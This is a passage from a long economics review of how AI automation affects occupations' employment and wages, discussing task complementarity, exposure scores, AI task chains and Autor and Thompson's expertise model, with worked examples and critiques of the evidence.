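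Even then, the remaining tasks do not necessarily become more valuable at the margin. Before automation, one more unit of quality in any task adds 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 units of output. Afterwards, one more unit in a remaining task adds 1 × 2.67 × 2.67, or about 7.1, because the machine's low quality outweighs the worker's improvement on the other two tasks. Mediocre automation can therefore be profitable for the firm and still reduce the reward for doing the rest of the job well. Extra quality in the remaining tasks is worth more than before only if the machine's quality is at least 1.13. If the machine matches the worker's earlier quality of 2, an extra unit adds about 14.

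Bessen, Denk and Meng (2022), in *The Remainder Effect*, add differences in workers' quality to Acemoglu and Restrepo's model of automation and reach a more favourable conclusion. They argue that automation displaces labour from some tasks but raises the returns to skill in the remaining ones, for both more and less skilled groups.

### Do exposure scores overstate displacement?

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores based on linear formulas overstate displacement when tasks are complements. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026), a study of exposure, acknowledges that two occupations with the same average score may fare differently if one has a bottleneck.

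However, complementarity alone does not make the scores too high. In the earlier example, where software does all of the lawyer's document review and clients bring no more cases than before, 40% of lawyers' jobs are lost if review and strategy are used in fixed proportions, which matches the exposure score. At an elasticity of 0.5, firms need 64% fewer lawyers, because plentiful review also replaces some of the strategy. As long as output stays the same, displacement under the constant-elasticity formula is never below the linear score, however strong the complementarity.

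Displacement can be lower than the score only if customers buy more of the product or pay more for a better one. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans discusses a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. If the tasks must be done in fixed proportions, each worker would produce ten times as much, so employment would fall unless customers bought ten times as much. Gans accepts that, with the same technology, lawyers might instead have less work and firms might employ fewer of them.

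The focus mechanism also requires that workers do the remaining tasks better when they spend more time on them. If two hours are enough to do each of the four tasks as well as anyone can, the spare time adds nothing to quality. The machine of quality 1 then cuts the value of each unit from 16 to 8, and the firm will want it only if the worker can use the spare hours to make more units. Like any ordinary productivity gain, this can eliminate jobs.

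Gong and Png (2023), in *Automation Enables Specialization*, tested whether relieving workers of one task improves their performance in another. In four supermarkets in Singapore, cashiers rotated between ordinary checkouts, where they scanned goods and took payment, and checkouts where a machine took payment. They scanned items more than 10% faster when they did not have to take payment, and cashiers who were slower at ordinary checkouts improved more. Gong and Png note that most earlier researchers on automation implicitly assumed that productivity in one task does not depend on the others, which rules out such an effect.

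Gong and Png's explanation differs slightly from the one in *O-Ring Automation*. They argue that putting effort into one task makes it harder to put effort into another, for instance because switching between tasks is tiring. At the ordinary checkouts, cashiers who scanned 1% faster took about 0.66% longer over payment, which fits this explanation. Gong and Png found no strong evidence that customers with easier purchases chose the machines, though they could not rule it out completely. The experiment measured speed in a simple task and provided no data on whether the cashiers earned more or the supermarkets hired more of them.

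The evidence for office work is mixed. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) cites a Danish study in which people who saved time by using chatbots spent most of it on other work rather than leisure, and about 8% of users had entirely new tasks. It also cites an experiment with Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into office software, which reduced the time workers spent on email but did not change the amount or mix of their tasks. Neither result shows whether the quality of the remaining work improved, as the focus mechanism predicts. Testing that would require measures of quality before and after adoption, which Gans lists among the data researchers still need to collect.

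### Where the protection ends

All of this assumes that at least one essential task still needs a person. Growiec (2021), in *Automation, Partial and Full*, studies what happens when none does. His model has two sub-tasks that are complements, with an elasticity of substitution below one. Within each sub-task, people and machines are substitutes, and in the simplest version they are perfect substitutes. Machines can do only the first sub-task under partial automation, but both under full automation. Growiec then lets machines become steadily more numerous and productive relative to people.

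| Machines relative to people | Who does what | Wage | Workers' share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | People do both sub-tasks, machines help with the first | Constant | Falls |
| More | Machines do all of the first, people all of the second | Rises | Rises |
| Many, if machines can also do the second | Machines do all of the first and share the second with people | Constant | Falls towards zero |

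The remaining work becomes more valuable, and wages start to rise, only when people have left the first sub-task entirely and their work in the second has become the bottleneck. Until then, each additional machine does what a person could have done. If machines can never do the second sub-task, workers' share of output approaches 100%, but wages and output both approach a ceiling, since a fixed number of people can do only so much of it. If machines become able to do it, output keeps growing but wages stop rising. When Growiec allows people and machines to be imperfect substitutes, wages keep rising even after machines can do both sub-tasks, though more slowly than output.

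Employment also depends on which case applies. In a version of the model where people choose how much to work, they work more as partial automation deepens and less as full automation deepens. When machines are perfect substitutes, wages eventually fall so low relative to the income from machines that nobody chooses to work. This version assumes that every household receives a share of the machines' output, so giving up work is much more comfortable than it would be for someone who owns no machines.

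Growiec's examples are less convincing than the model. He contrasts the bookseller Borders, which automated its inventory and invoicing, with Amazon, which he describes as delivering books without any human input. This overlooks warehouse staff and drivers. Amazon automated much of what bookshop employees did, but not the last human task, and the people who do it are not especially well paid. Work that is an essential bottleneck can still be poorly paid if many people can do it.

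The protection can also end abruptly. If machines already do three of the four tasks in the earlier example, the worker puts all eight hours into the last one and does it at a quality of 8. Keeping the worker instead of a fourth machine then adds 48 units of output if the machines have a quality of 2, 256 at a quality of 4, 432 at 6, and nothing at 8. The worker becomes steadily more valuable for most of the time that the machines are improving, so rising pay is no evidence that the job is safe.

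Firms' incentives add to the risk. Imas argues that a firm will invest more to automate the last human task in a job than one of twenty, because automating the last one saves the whole wage. Imas therefore considers lorry drivers, who mostly drive, to be at greater risk than management consultants, although consultants have higher exposure scores. The argument is sound for a job that really has one core task, but the number of tasks depends on how finely one describes the work. City driving, motorway driving and dealing with a breakdown could count as one task or three, and a firm that can automate only the motorway driving still needs people for the rest.

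A high wage for the last remaining task also gives the firm more reason to replace the worker. Gans therefore considers the effect on wages less predictable once full automation is a credible prospect, because the worker contributes more but the firm has a better alternative when they negotiate.

Whether workers as a whole ever reach this point depends on how many difficult tasks there are. In the model by Korinek and Suh (2024), tasks differ in complexity, and machines gradually become able to do more complex ones. If there are enough highly complex tasks, with no upper limit to their complexity, people always have enough work and wages may rise forever. These tasks protect a particular occupation only if it includes some of them. If a machine takes over a driver's entire job, the driver gains from bottlenecks elsewhere only by moving into work where they exist, or if higher demand for labour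 there raises wages more widely.

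## Does it matter how exposed tasks are arranged within a job?

Telemarketers and sales managers have similar average exposure to AI systems that deal with customers. But sales managers' exposure is concentrated in a few tasks, so Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, expect them to lose fewer jobs than telemarketers. Average exposure also leaves out the order in which people do their tasks, which affects whether an employer can automate several of them at once.

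### Exposure in one task or in all of them

Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) contrast the automatic telephone exchange, which displaced switchboard operators, with a tool that files expense reports for academic economists. The operators had little other work to turn to, but the economists can spend the time they save on the rest of their job.

Suppose a job has four tasks, each of which takes ten hours a week and is worth $40 an hour. One technology competes with the worker in all four tasks and lowers the value of an hour's work in each by 20%. Another lowers it by 80% in one task and does not affect the others. If the worker keeps the same schedule, a week's work is worth $1,280 instead of $1,600 in both cases. With the first technology, moving time between tasks does not help. With the second, the worker can drop the automated task and spend its ten hours on the other three. This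 brings the value back to $1,600 if the extra hours are as productive as the earlier ones. If doubling the time spent on a task yields only 41% more output, a week's work is worth at most about $1,395, however the worker divides the time.

### Measuring what firms use AI for

Hampole and colleagues looked for this effect in publicly traded American firms between 2014 and 2023. They used a language model to extract more than a million uses of AI from about 500,000 job descriptions in the online CVs of employees who built the firms' AI. They then compared each use's meaning with that of each O\*NET task, and counted a task as exposed to a use if the pair was among the most similar 5%. A task's exposure in a firm is the share of the firm's uses that match it, scaled up for firms with more uses. The same occupation can therefore be more exposed at one employer than at another. Many of JPMorgan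 Chase's uses concern financial forecasting, while many of Walmart's concern pricing and supply chains.

Similar wording does not show whether AI replaces workers in a task or helps them, so the researchers also examined job advertisements. When a task's exposure was one standard deviation higher, the firm's advertisements mentioned the related skills about 2% less over the next five years, relative to other tasks in the same occupation and firm. They take this as evidence that AI replaced labour in those tasks. The effect is small, and advertisements record what employers ask for rather than what workers do.

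### Why both the mean and the concentration matter

In their model, better technology lowers the price of the software that can do each task, and workers divide a fixed number of hours among their tasks. The percentage change in an occupation's employment at a firm is then approximately

a × m + b × C + the effect of the firm's growth + economy-wide effects

where

- m = w₁ε₁ + … + wₙεₙ
- C = w₁(ε₁ − m)² + … + wₙ(εₙ − m)²

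Here ε₁ is the improvement in technology for the first task, and w₁ is the task's weight, for which the researchers use O\*NET importance ratings. The mean improvement is m, and the variance around it is C, which they call concentration. If the technology improves by 0.2 in each of four equal tasks, m is 0.2 and C is zero. If it improves by 0.8 in one task and not at all in the others, m is still 0.2 but C is 0.12.

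The number a is negative if software replaces labour within a task more easily than the firm can replace one occupation's output with another's. Otherwise, the firm would use so much more of the cheaper output that employment would rise. The number b is positive because workers who can move to unaffected tasks earn more, and higher earnings attract people to the job. In Hampole and colleagues' formula, b is proportional to a square, so it cannot be negative even if the tasks within a job are substitutes. They interpret a positive b as a sign that the tasks are complements, but a positive estimate is weak evidence about the elasticity of substitution between tasks, though it is consistent with workers moving their time.

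### What happened to employment

Firms do not adopt AI at random, so a simple comparison could mislead. The researchers therefore predicted each firm's use of AI from the universities where it hired between 2005 and 2009, and from how many of those universities' graduates later went into AI work. State Street, for example, hired mainly in New England, while its competitor BNY Mellon hired mainly in Pennsylvania, New York and New Jersey. The researchers used the pattern at all other firms to predict which occupations a firm's AI would affect. The table shows the estimated effect on an occupation's employment at a firm over five years.

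| One standard deviation more of | Simple regression | Using predicted AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Mean exposure | −5.7% to −8.7% | −10.4% to −15.6% |
| Concentration | +1.3% to +1.9% | +7.5% to +9.1% |
| The firm's overall use of AI | +10% to +11% | Almost +20% |

The estimates all have the signs that the model predicts. The size of the concentration effect is much less certain, since one method gives an estimate about five times as large as the other. Hampole and colleagues attribute the gap to measurement error. This is plausible because many firms have only a few recorded uses of AI, but the error would have to be large to produce a gap that wide.

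The third row is the offset from firm growth. By the second method, revenue grew 9.7 percentage points more over five years in firms with one standard deviation more AI use, and employment grew 6.8 points more. This affects the distribution of jobs because well-paid occupations are more common in firms that use AI heavily. High mean exposure alone would have reduced the best-paid occupations' share of employment by about 7% over five years. With concentration and firm growth included, the researchers estimate that this share rose by about 3%, and that the share of occupations in the middle 60% of the pay distribution hardly changed.

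Business and financial occupations still lost 2.2%, while legal occupations gained 7.6%. Food preparation and serving occupations lost 4.6%, largely because their employers rarely adopt AI and so grew more slowly than firms that adopted it.

These are all relative changes. If firms that use AI grow by taking customers from firms that do not, the growth offset moves jobs between employers without adding any, and the study's method cannot distinguish these moves from net job growth. The researchers also left out computer occupations, whose members often build or maintain the AI, and the study's data largely predate generative AI.

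### When one step leads to the next

Concentration does not depend on the order of tasks. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) treats production as a sequence of steps, each corresponding to an O\*NET task. A person can do a step by hand, or ask AI to do it and check the result, repeating the request until the AI succeeds. If requesting and checking takes k minutes per attempt and the AI succeeds with probability q, the step takes k/q minutes on average.

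The AI can also pass its output straight to the next step, so that a person checks only the end of the run. Demirer and colleagues call such a run a chain. If it has n steps, the person's expected time is

k / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

where k is now the time for requesting and checking the final step. Another step in the chain adds no checking, but it lowers the chance that the whole chain succeeds. As in the O-ring model, the probabilities multiply.

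Suppose a lawyer has to find court cases on a question, select the ones that apply, and summarise them. These steps take 30, 8 and 30 minutes by hand. Requesting and checking AI output takes 10 minutes per attempt, and the AI succeeds 95% of the time at finding cases, 80% at selecting them and 95% at summarising them.

| Arrangement | Lawyer's expected minutes |
|---|---|
| Everything by hand | 68 |
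| AI does each step, lawyer checks each | 33.6 |
| AI finds and summarises, lawyer selects by hand | 29.1 |
| AI does everything, lawyer checks after selecting and after summarising | 23.7 |
| AI does everything, lawyer checks only the summary | 13.9 |

The fastest arrangement automates the selection of cases, even though this step alone takes the lawyer 8 minutes by hand and 12.5 with AI. Selecting by hand would break the chain of AI steps, and the lawyer would have to check the AI's work twice. Automating selection saves time because the AI is good at the steps before and after it. If the AI were very bad at those two steps, the lawyer would do all three by hand. An exposure score that compares person and machine one task at a time would not capture this dependence on neighboring steps.

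Progress in AI can also have delayed effects. If the AI selects the right cases less than about 38% of the time, the lawyer does better to select them by hand, so improvements in the AI's selection save no time. Above that rate, the lawyer stops selecting cases, and every further improvement saves time.

The example assumes that checking the summary takes 10 minutes no matter how much of the earlier work the AI did. A careful lawyer might need longer to check a summary of cases that nobody has looked at. If that check took more than 17 minutes per attempt, while the other checks still took 10, adding a check after the selection would be better. The model also assumes that the person notices every failure, which makes long chains look safer than they are.

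Order can matter even when the tasks and their scores are identical. Demirer and colleagues give an example with ten steps, each of which takes five units of time to do by hand and one unit to check. The AI always succeeds at the five easy steps and succeeds only 10% of the time at the five hard ones. Doing every step by hand takes 50 units. With the best use of AI, the work takes 30 units if easy and hard steps alternate, but 26 if the easy steps come first, because a single check then covers all five. The mean and the concentration of exposure are the same in both cases.

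### Do people use AI in chains?

Demirer and colleagues tested the theory on 872 occupations. They measured exposure using the human ratings in *GPTs are GPTs*, and counted a task as done with AI if it appeared in Anthropic's data on conversations with Claude. O\*NET does not list tasks in the order people do them, so the researchers had a language model, GPT-5-mini, put each occupation's tasks in sequence. The figures here come from the February 2026 version of their paper.

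They first checked whether tasks done with AI tend to follow one another. The average run of these tasks was 1.45 tasks long, longer than in almost all of 1,000 random reorderings, so the clustering is unlikely to be due to chance. But with an average that low, most of the "chains" must be single tasks.

The second test compares occupations whose exposed tasks are clustered with others whose exposed tasks are scattered. It uses a fragmentation index, which is the number of tasks that would remain if every run of exposed tasks were merged into one, divided by the original number. For a job with five tasks, two of them exposed and adjacent, the index is 4/5. Sales engineers, history teachers and supervisors of firefighters each have 25 tasks, eight of them exposed. Among these three occupations, people use AI for a larger share of tasks where the exposed tasks are more clustered. Across all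 occupations, when the index is 0.1 higher, the share of tasks done with AI is 1.4 to 2.3 percentage points lower.

That result holds only if chains can include tasks that need extra software (group E2). With chains of E1 tasks alone, the relationship is not statistically significant. When E2 tasks are included, the index falls as an occupation has more exposed tasks, E2 tasks among them, next to each other, but the regression adjusts only for the share of E1 tasks. Some of the apparent effect of arrangement may therefore be an effect of having more E2 tasks.

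The third test, which is the most convincing, compares similar tasks that have different neighbours. It relies on O\*NET's grouping of similar tasks from different occupations into "detailed work activities". People used AI for about 13% of all tasks. In a sample of 10,708 tasks, a task was 12 percentage points more likely to be done with AI if the task just before it was, and likewise for the task just after it. When only tasks within the same detailed activity are compared, the difference falls to 4 or 5 points, and tasks two places away then make no difference.

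The data record conversations about tasks, not the flow of work between them, so even this does not show that anyone let AI output pass unchecked from one step to the next. Neighbouring tasks may simply draw on the same documents or suit the same kind of user. The theory requires the AI to do every step of a chain except the last largely by itself. When the researchers looked only at tasks done this way, the effects were smaller and often not statistically significant. They do not claim that the relationships are causal.

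### More code, fewer extra releases

Large gains in one task can lead to much smaller gains in the finished product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to a September 2026 MIT Sloan article.

The obvious explanation is a bottleneck. Someone has to decide what to build, review the code and test it, and if none of that gets faster, software output rises by a smaller percentage than the amount of code. This can happen even if the tasks are not strong complements. If the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work is one, coding has a weight of a quarter, and the other work does not change, 180% more coding raises output by 29%. If programmers had to combine coding and other work in fixed proportions, coding and releases would have risen by the same percentage, unless the extra code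 was going to waste.

Other explanations fit the two figures equally well. Programmers may put more into each release, or AI may write longer code for the same function, so that activity overstates progress. Projects begun with AI may not have reached release yet. Programmers may also spend the time they save on something else, as in Gans's example of a software engineer who uses AI for documentation and routine debugging, then refines a tool they enjoy working on. There may also be too little demand for more software. The MIT Sloan article reports that downloads did not rise in line with releases, and a bottleneck between coding and release cannot explain that gap.

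Data on the stages between writing code and releasing it would help to separate these explanations, because a bottleneck in review should produce a growing queue of finished code and weak demand should not. The comparison may also exaggerate the gap, because 180% is the top of a range.

### Would an index with two numbers do better?

Hampole and colleagues' results suggest that considering the concentration of exposure as well as its mean would improve predictions about employment within firms. Near the 90th percentile of pay, mean exposure alone implies a 2.8% fall in employment over five years, and including concentration reduces this to 1.5%. The two measures have a correlation of 0.67, so concentration adds information that the mean lacks.

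The most widely used scores, however, can't measure how concentrated exposure is within a job. If every task scores either 0 or 1, the variance is always A(1 − A), where A is the occupation's average score. Every occupation with an average of 0.4 then has a variance of 0.24, so the variance adds nothing to the average. Scoring E2 tasks ½ breaks this link, but the ½ only reflects the need for someone to build the software. A job made up entirely of E2 tasks would misleadingly appear to have evenly spread, partial exposure. A useful measure of concentration needs graded estimates of how much of each task AI can do.

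Concentration does not always protect jobs either. Suppose one tool cuts the time for each of the four equal tasks by 20%, while another cuts the time for only one of them by 80%. If output stays the same and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, the first tool reduces the hours needed by 20% and the second by 26%. Workers who can shift their time between tasks produce more per hour, but this supports employment only if the firm can sell the extra output.

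An index with both numbers would still give the two ten-step jobs the same score, although AI saves 20 units of time in one and 24 in the other. The score would also be the same whether the automated task was the hardest part of the job or the easiest. Even with data on what each firm used AI for, Hampole and colleagues could attribute only about 16% of the variation in employment growth across occupations to AI. Around half of that share came through firms' overall use of AI rather than the exposure of particular tasks.

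## Why can automation raise an occupation's wage while cutting its employment, or do the reverse?

Accounting clerks and inventory clerks, who both lost routine record-keeping to computers, fared very differently in employment as well as pay.

| Occupation | Workers in 1980 | Workers in 2018 | Hourly pay in 1980 | Hourly pay in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
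| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

In constant dollars, the pay of accounting clerks rose by 39% while their number fell by 32%. The pay of inventory clerks fell by 13% while their number rose by 175%. A change in employers' demand for labour normally moves pay and employment in the same direction, so when they move in opposite directions, a change in the supply of workers is the more likely cause. Autor and Thompson argue that automation causes such changes in supply because removing a task from a job can change who is able to do it.

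### The hardest remaining task

Suppose 1,000 clerks earn $20 an hour. They spend half their time on difficult tasks that only they can do, and half on easy tasks that anyone can do. People without the clerks' expertise earn $16 in other jobs. Software then takes over one of these halves at negligible cost, so each clerk can handle twice as many accounts. Customers respond strongly to price, with a demand elasticity of 2.

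If the software takes over the easy half, only the same 1,000 people can still do the job. Output doubles and the price falls by 29%, so an hour of a clerk's time now brings in 2 × 0.71 × $20, or about $28. Competition among firms raises the clerks' wage to that level, and employment stays at 1,000.

If the software takes over the difficult half, anyone can do what is left, and people move in from other jobs until the wage falls to $16. By then, 3,125 clerks produce 6.25 times the original output, which sells at 40% of the original price. Exposure is 50% in both cases.

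Autor and Thompson's full model ranks workers and tasks on a single scale of expertise. A worker can do every task at or below their own level and none above it. Each occupation has a hardest task, at level φ, and a range of easier ones. Some of these are generic tasks, which need no expertise and which machines cannot do. Anyone in the occupation must be able to do every task that machines have not taken over. Machines start at the bottom of the expert tasks and work upwards, and I is the level they have reached. The wage in an occupation is

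w = [(Y/L) × (1 − α) × (η/r)^(α(λ−1))]^(1/(λ − α(λ−1)))

where L is the number of workers in the occupation, α is the share of its tasks that machines do, η is the productivity of machines and r is their rent. Y is the output of the whole economy, and λ is the elasticity of substitution between the products of different occupations.

As long as I is below φ, the job requires the same expertise as before, so L does not change. As machines take over more of the easier tasks, α rises. This lowers 1 − α, because people have less to do, but raises the next term, because the product becomes cheaper and customers buy more. The model assumes that machines are productive enough for the second effect to be larger, so the wage rises.

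When I reaches φ, automation removes the last expert task. The share α hardly changes at that moment, but anyone can now enter the occupation, so employment L jumps and the wage drops to the level of other jobs that need no expertise. If λ is 4, as in the paper's illustrations, and machines do 31% of the tasks, a 20% fall in the wage accompanies a doubling of employment. Pay rises until just before it drops, much as it can in Gans and Goldfarb's model when machines are about to take over a worker's last task.

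The same task can be expert in one occupation and inexpert in another. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson give the example of proofreading, which is a side task for professors but an expert task for editorial assistants. Proofreading software could raise the value of a professor's time and lower an editorial assistant's pay.

The effect can also reverse within an occupation. In Amazon's warehouses, software took over tracking and calculation, leaving people to count and stock. If robots take over the stocking, as the company plans, the remaining jobs may be fewer, more technical and better paid.

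### Measuring expertise by the rarity of words

To test the model, Autor and Thompson needed to measure how much expertise a task requires. They reasoned that specialists use a technical term when it saves them a long explanation. Economists, for example, say "elasticity" instead of spelling out the definition each time, and few other people need the word. A task description that contains such terms probably describes expert work.

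They took word frequencies from a 1995 guide to the vocabulary of school and college texts. If U is the number of times a word occurs per million words, adjusted for how widely it is spread across subjects, its expertise score is

100 − 10 × (log₁₀U + 4)

"Color" scores 39 and "luminance" 69.5, which means "luminance" is roughly a thousand times rarer. "Pernicious" is also rare, but it counts as less expert than an equally rare technical term because it appears in many subjects. A task's score is the average over its words, and an occupation's score is the average over its tasks. The scores are then expressed in standard deviations.

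A word can be rare in textbooks without being an expert word. To account for words like "mop", the researchers adjusted the scores using a list of words that ten-year-olds know. Some results are still odd. Dental assistants score higher than computer scientists. In lecture slides from March 2026, Autor and Thompson list a score of 11.3 for operating punchcard machines, a task from 1977, and 4.2 for an air traffic controller's task of monitoring aircraft. Among managers, whose task descriptions use vague phrases such as "improve efficiency", higher scores go with lower pay.

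To find out which tasks each occupation had gained and lost, the researchers next compared the 1977 Dictionary of Occupational Titles with the 2018 version of O\*NET. The two sources describe the same work in different words, so the researchers matched tasks using text embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. A 1977 task counts as retained if its embedding is close enough to that of some 2018 task, and as removed otherwise. A 2018 task with no close match in 1977 counts as added. The researchers set the cut-off for closeness after checking 600 proposed matches by hand, and obtained results for 303 occupations.

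This method can count a new tool as a new task. For file clerks, it treats entering data on punched cards as a removed task and entering data into a computer as an added one, though both are data entry. Removed tasks raised the file clerks' score by 0.23 standard deviations and added tasks lowered it by 0.28, so a few doubtful matches can change the result for an occupation. Random mistakes would tend to make a relationship with pay harder to detect. Obsolete vocabulary is a more serious problem, because a removed task may seem expert only because the old machine's name is now rare.

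### Expertise and the number of tasks

Occupations that scored one standard deviation higher on expertise paid about 18% more in 1980 and 36% more in 2018. After adjustment for workers' education, the gaps were 14% and 18%. The slides also include a 2008 survey in which 1,295 workers described their duties in their own words. Workers who used more expert vocabulary earned more, but adjusting for occupation, education and other characteristics shrank the association by three quarters and left it only marginally significant.

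The main test is whether changes in expertise predict changes in pay and employment. The estimates in this table cover 1980 to 2018 and compare occupations within 12 broad groups.

| Change per decade | Hourly pay | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Average expertise of tasks rises by 0.1 standard deviations | +1.8% | −5.1% |
| Number of tasks rises by 10% | +3.3% | +14% |

An occupation's pay and employment move in opposite directions when the expertise it requires changes, and in the same direction when its number of tasks changes. Autor and Thompson therefore interpret a change in expertise as a shift in the supply of qualified workers, and a change in the number of tasks as a shift in demand for their work. The two changes are almost uncorrelated across occupations, which makes their effects easier to estimate separately.

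The effect on pay appears both when occupations lose tasks and when they gain them. The effect on employment comes almost entirely from lost tasks, and the estimate for added tasks is too imprecise to tell whether they affect employment. Lost tasks are more relevant to a theory of automation, although a task can also disappear from a job because a firm outsources it or gives it to someone else.

These relationships explain little of what happened to any particular occupation. On their own, changes in expertise account for less than 4% of the variation in pay growth between occupations and just over 2% of the variation in employment growth. This may be partly because the measure is crude.

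In another pair of examples from the slides, the number of taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose by 249% between 1980 and 2018 and their pay rose by 16%, while the number of proofreaders fell by 60% and their pay rose by 44%. In other occupations, employment rose by 49% and pay by 20%. Satellite navigation made it less important for taxi drivers to know the streets, which fits the model. But ride-hailing companies also let people drive passengers without a taxi licence, which would have increased the number of drivers even if their tasks had stayed the same.

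### Why routine work lost jobs but not always pay

Economists have known since the mid-2000s that employment in occupations with many routine tasks was shrinking in rich countries. Pay in these occupations often did not fall, although a drop in demand for the work should have reduced pay as well as employment.

In Autor and Thompson's explanation, routine tasks were the difficult part of some jobs and the easy part of others. Simple calculations could be the most demanding work in basic clerical jobs, while filing and data entry distracted many professionals from more demanding work. Computers would then have lowered pay where routine tasks were the difficult part of the job and raised it where they were the easy part, with no clear effect on average. Autor and Thompson cite a 2013 study by Ben-Ner and Urtasun in which computers similarly simplified low-skill occupations and made high-skill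 ones more complex.

To test the explanation, they had GPT-4.1 identify which tasks were routine, and agreed with it on 89 of the 100 they checked. Routine tasks made up half of all tasks in 1977, 66% of those that later disappeared, and 17% of those that were added. For each occupation, they calculated how much average expertise would have changed if the occupation had lost all its routine tasks and nothing else. This prediction uses only the 1977 task list, so later changes in pay cannot have influenced it.

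Pay changed as predicted, growing about 5% faster per decade for each standard deviation of predicted gain in expertise and correspondingly slower for predicted losses. Pay also grew more slowly in occupations with a larger share of routine tasks, whether or not those tasks were expert.

However, other changes could have produced the same pattern in pay. The premium for expertise roughly doubled over the period, as did many other rewards for education and skill. This would have raised pay in occupations whose nonroutine tasks were difficult, even if computers had not removed any tasks. But a rising premium would not explain why employment fell in these occupations, so the employment results are important for distinguishing the two explanations.

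Those results are sensitive to which occupations are included. Across all 300 occupations in this test, the predicted change in expertise has no detectable effect on employment: the estimate is −1.6% per decade for each standard deviation, with a standard error of 4 points. When the researchers leave out four occupations (telephone operators, office machine operators, textile machine operators, and lathe and milling machine operators), the estimate becomes −16% and is highly significant.

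They justify this on the grounds that every job in the model has some tasks that machines cannot do, which was hardly true of these four. But they identified the four by their exceptionally large falls in employment, which is the outcome the test is supposed to explain. At best, the result applies to occupations that survive automation. It also provides little evidence about the decline of clerical and factory work as a whole, since the comparison is only between occupations in the same broad group.

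The evidence therefore supports the explanation better for pay than for employment. The main estimates show an employment effect whether or not the four occupations are included, but they do not isolate the effect of automation.

### Does the model explain the accounting clerks?

In the model, the number of workers in an occupation stays constant as long as the job requires expertise, though it declines relative to occupations that have just opened up to everyone. The actual number of accounting clerks fell by about half a million, so something outside the model must have contributed.

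Autor and Thompson often describe the accounting clerks' case differently, writing that fewer people qualify once the easy tasks are gone. This does not follow from their assumptions. If every clerk already had to be able to do the hardest task, removing an easy one disqualifies nobody. Their model uses the maximum expertise a job requires, but their data measure the average, and removing easy tasks raises only the average. They acknowledge this difference in a footnote but do not discuss what it implies for employment.

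One possible explanation for the gap is that jobs never bundled tasks so strictly. A large accounts department in 1980 may have employed some clerks who only posted entries and others who resolved discrepancies. If software replaced the first group, employment would fall and average pay would rise. Suppose the 32% of jobs that disappeared had paid $8 an hour in 1980. The other clerks would already have averaged about $15.40, and almost half of the rise in average pay to $18.17 would come from the loss of lower-paid clerks rather than from raises.

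The researchers tried to separate changes in who works in an occupation from changes in what similar workers earn there. Both seem to contribute, but the estimates are too imprecise to show how much each does.

### Saturated demand

Employment may also have fallen because customers did not want much more accounting, even at a lower price. Autor and Thompson concede that this is plausible, but their model excludes it by setting λ above one, which means that a lower price always increases sales enough to raise the occupation's revenue.

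Suppose the demand elasticity in the example of the 1,000 clerks is 0.5 instead of 2. If software takes over the easy half of the tasks and all the clerks stay, the price falls 75% and they can earn only $10 an hour. About 210 of them therefore leave for the jobs that pay $16, which raises the pay of the other 790 to $16 as well. The result is the same if software takes over the difficult half. Demand for the clerks is now so low that their expertise is no longer scarce, so it makes no difference which tasks remain.

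Saturated demand can thus explain why there are fewer accounting clerks, but by itself it would lower the pay of those who remain. To explain their higher pay, we would also have to assume that the lower-paid clerks left or that the remaining work became more valuable for some other reason. Data on prices and the volume of accounting work would help distinguish these possibilities, but the regressions include neither.

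The inventory clerks are harder to explain without a change in labor supply. Online shopping surely increased demand for warehouse workers, but that would have raised their pay. Their lower pay suggests that many more people became available for the work, though weaker unions or lower pay in other jobs open to the same people could have had a similar effect.

### One scale of expertise, and other barriers to entry

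The model ranks occupations on a single scale, which implies that workers can do any job ranked below their own. Electricians score well above proofreaders, so in the model any electrician could work as a proofreader. The researchers use one scale to keep the mathematics manageable, and say the important point is that experts can do less expert work but not the reverse. That assumption is reasonable within a profession, since a surgeon can take a patient's temperature. Between professions, the single scale exaggerates how many people can enter a job that loses its hardest task, because the remaining tasks may still need abilities that most outsiders lack. When fewer people can enter, pay falls less and employment grows less.

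The law can also keep people out of an occupation after one of its tasks has become easy. Autor and Thompson expect that AI systems that can diagnose complex conditions could lower doctors' pay and let nurse practitioners take on more of their work. They say medical associations will surely try to stop this. As long as only doctors may legally make a diagnosis, how much expertise a diagnosis takes has little effect on who can enter the occupation.

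They also apply the model to software engineers. Senior engineers mostly lose inexpert tasks, such as writing standard code, and should earn more. For junior engineers, writing basic code was the expert part of the job, so the model predicts lower starting pay but possibly more jobs, as people with less technical training enter. That prediction depends on employers still having enough work for beginners.

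### Gains and losses relative to other occupations

All these estimates compare occupations with one another, so a negative estimate for pay means that pay grew more slowly than elsewhere, not necessarily that it fell. Relative to other occupations, where employment grew by 49% and pay by 20%, the number of accounting clerks fell by about 54% and their pay rose by 16%, while the number of inventory clerks rose by 85% and their pay fell by 28%.

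The comparison also removes any effect that automation has on all occupations at once. In the model, the wage for work that needs no expertise rises as automation advances, so people who were never experts gain. But there are always some losers, the people whose expertise has just become unnecessary. Whether average pay rises depends partly on the supply of machines, which the model holds fixed. Autor and Thompson note that if firms could add machines freely, all the benefits of automation would eventually go to workers.

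## How do workers' unobserved skills decide who gains?

Data on occupations don't show which tasks each worker does, though surveys like the one Arntz and colleagues used can fill that gap. They also don't show a worker's skill portfolio, which is how good the worker is at each task, including tasks outside the current job. Skills are harder to observe, especially in tasks the worker has never done, but they determine what the worker can earn once a machine takes over part of the job.

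### What the same task pays different people

In *Putting Tasks to the Test*, Autor and Handel (2013) used a representative survey that asked workers about their own analytical, routine and manual tasks. The answers varied substantially within and between occupations, and predicted pay differences even among workers in the same occupation. In *Tasks, Occupations and Wages in OECD Countries*, Agasisti, Johnes and Paccagnella (2020) applied the same framework to 20 countries.

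It is tempting to treat such a pay difference as the price of a task, but people choose their occupations partly by what they are good at. Suppose four workers could each do either analysis or sales:

| Worker | Hourly pay in analysis | Hourly pay in sales | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $30 | $20 | Analysis |
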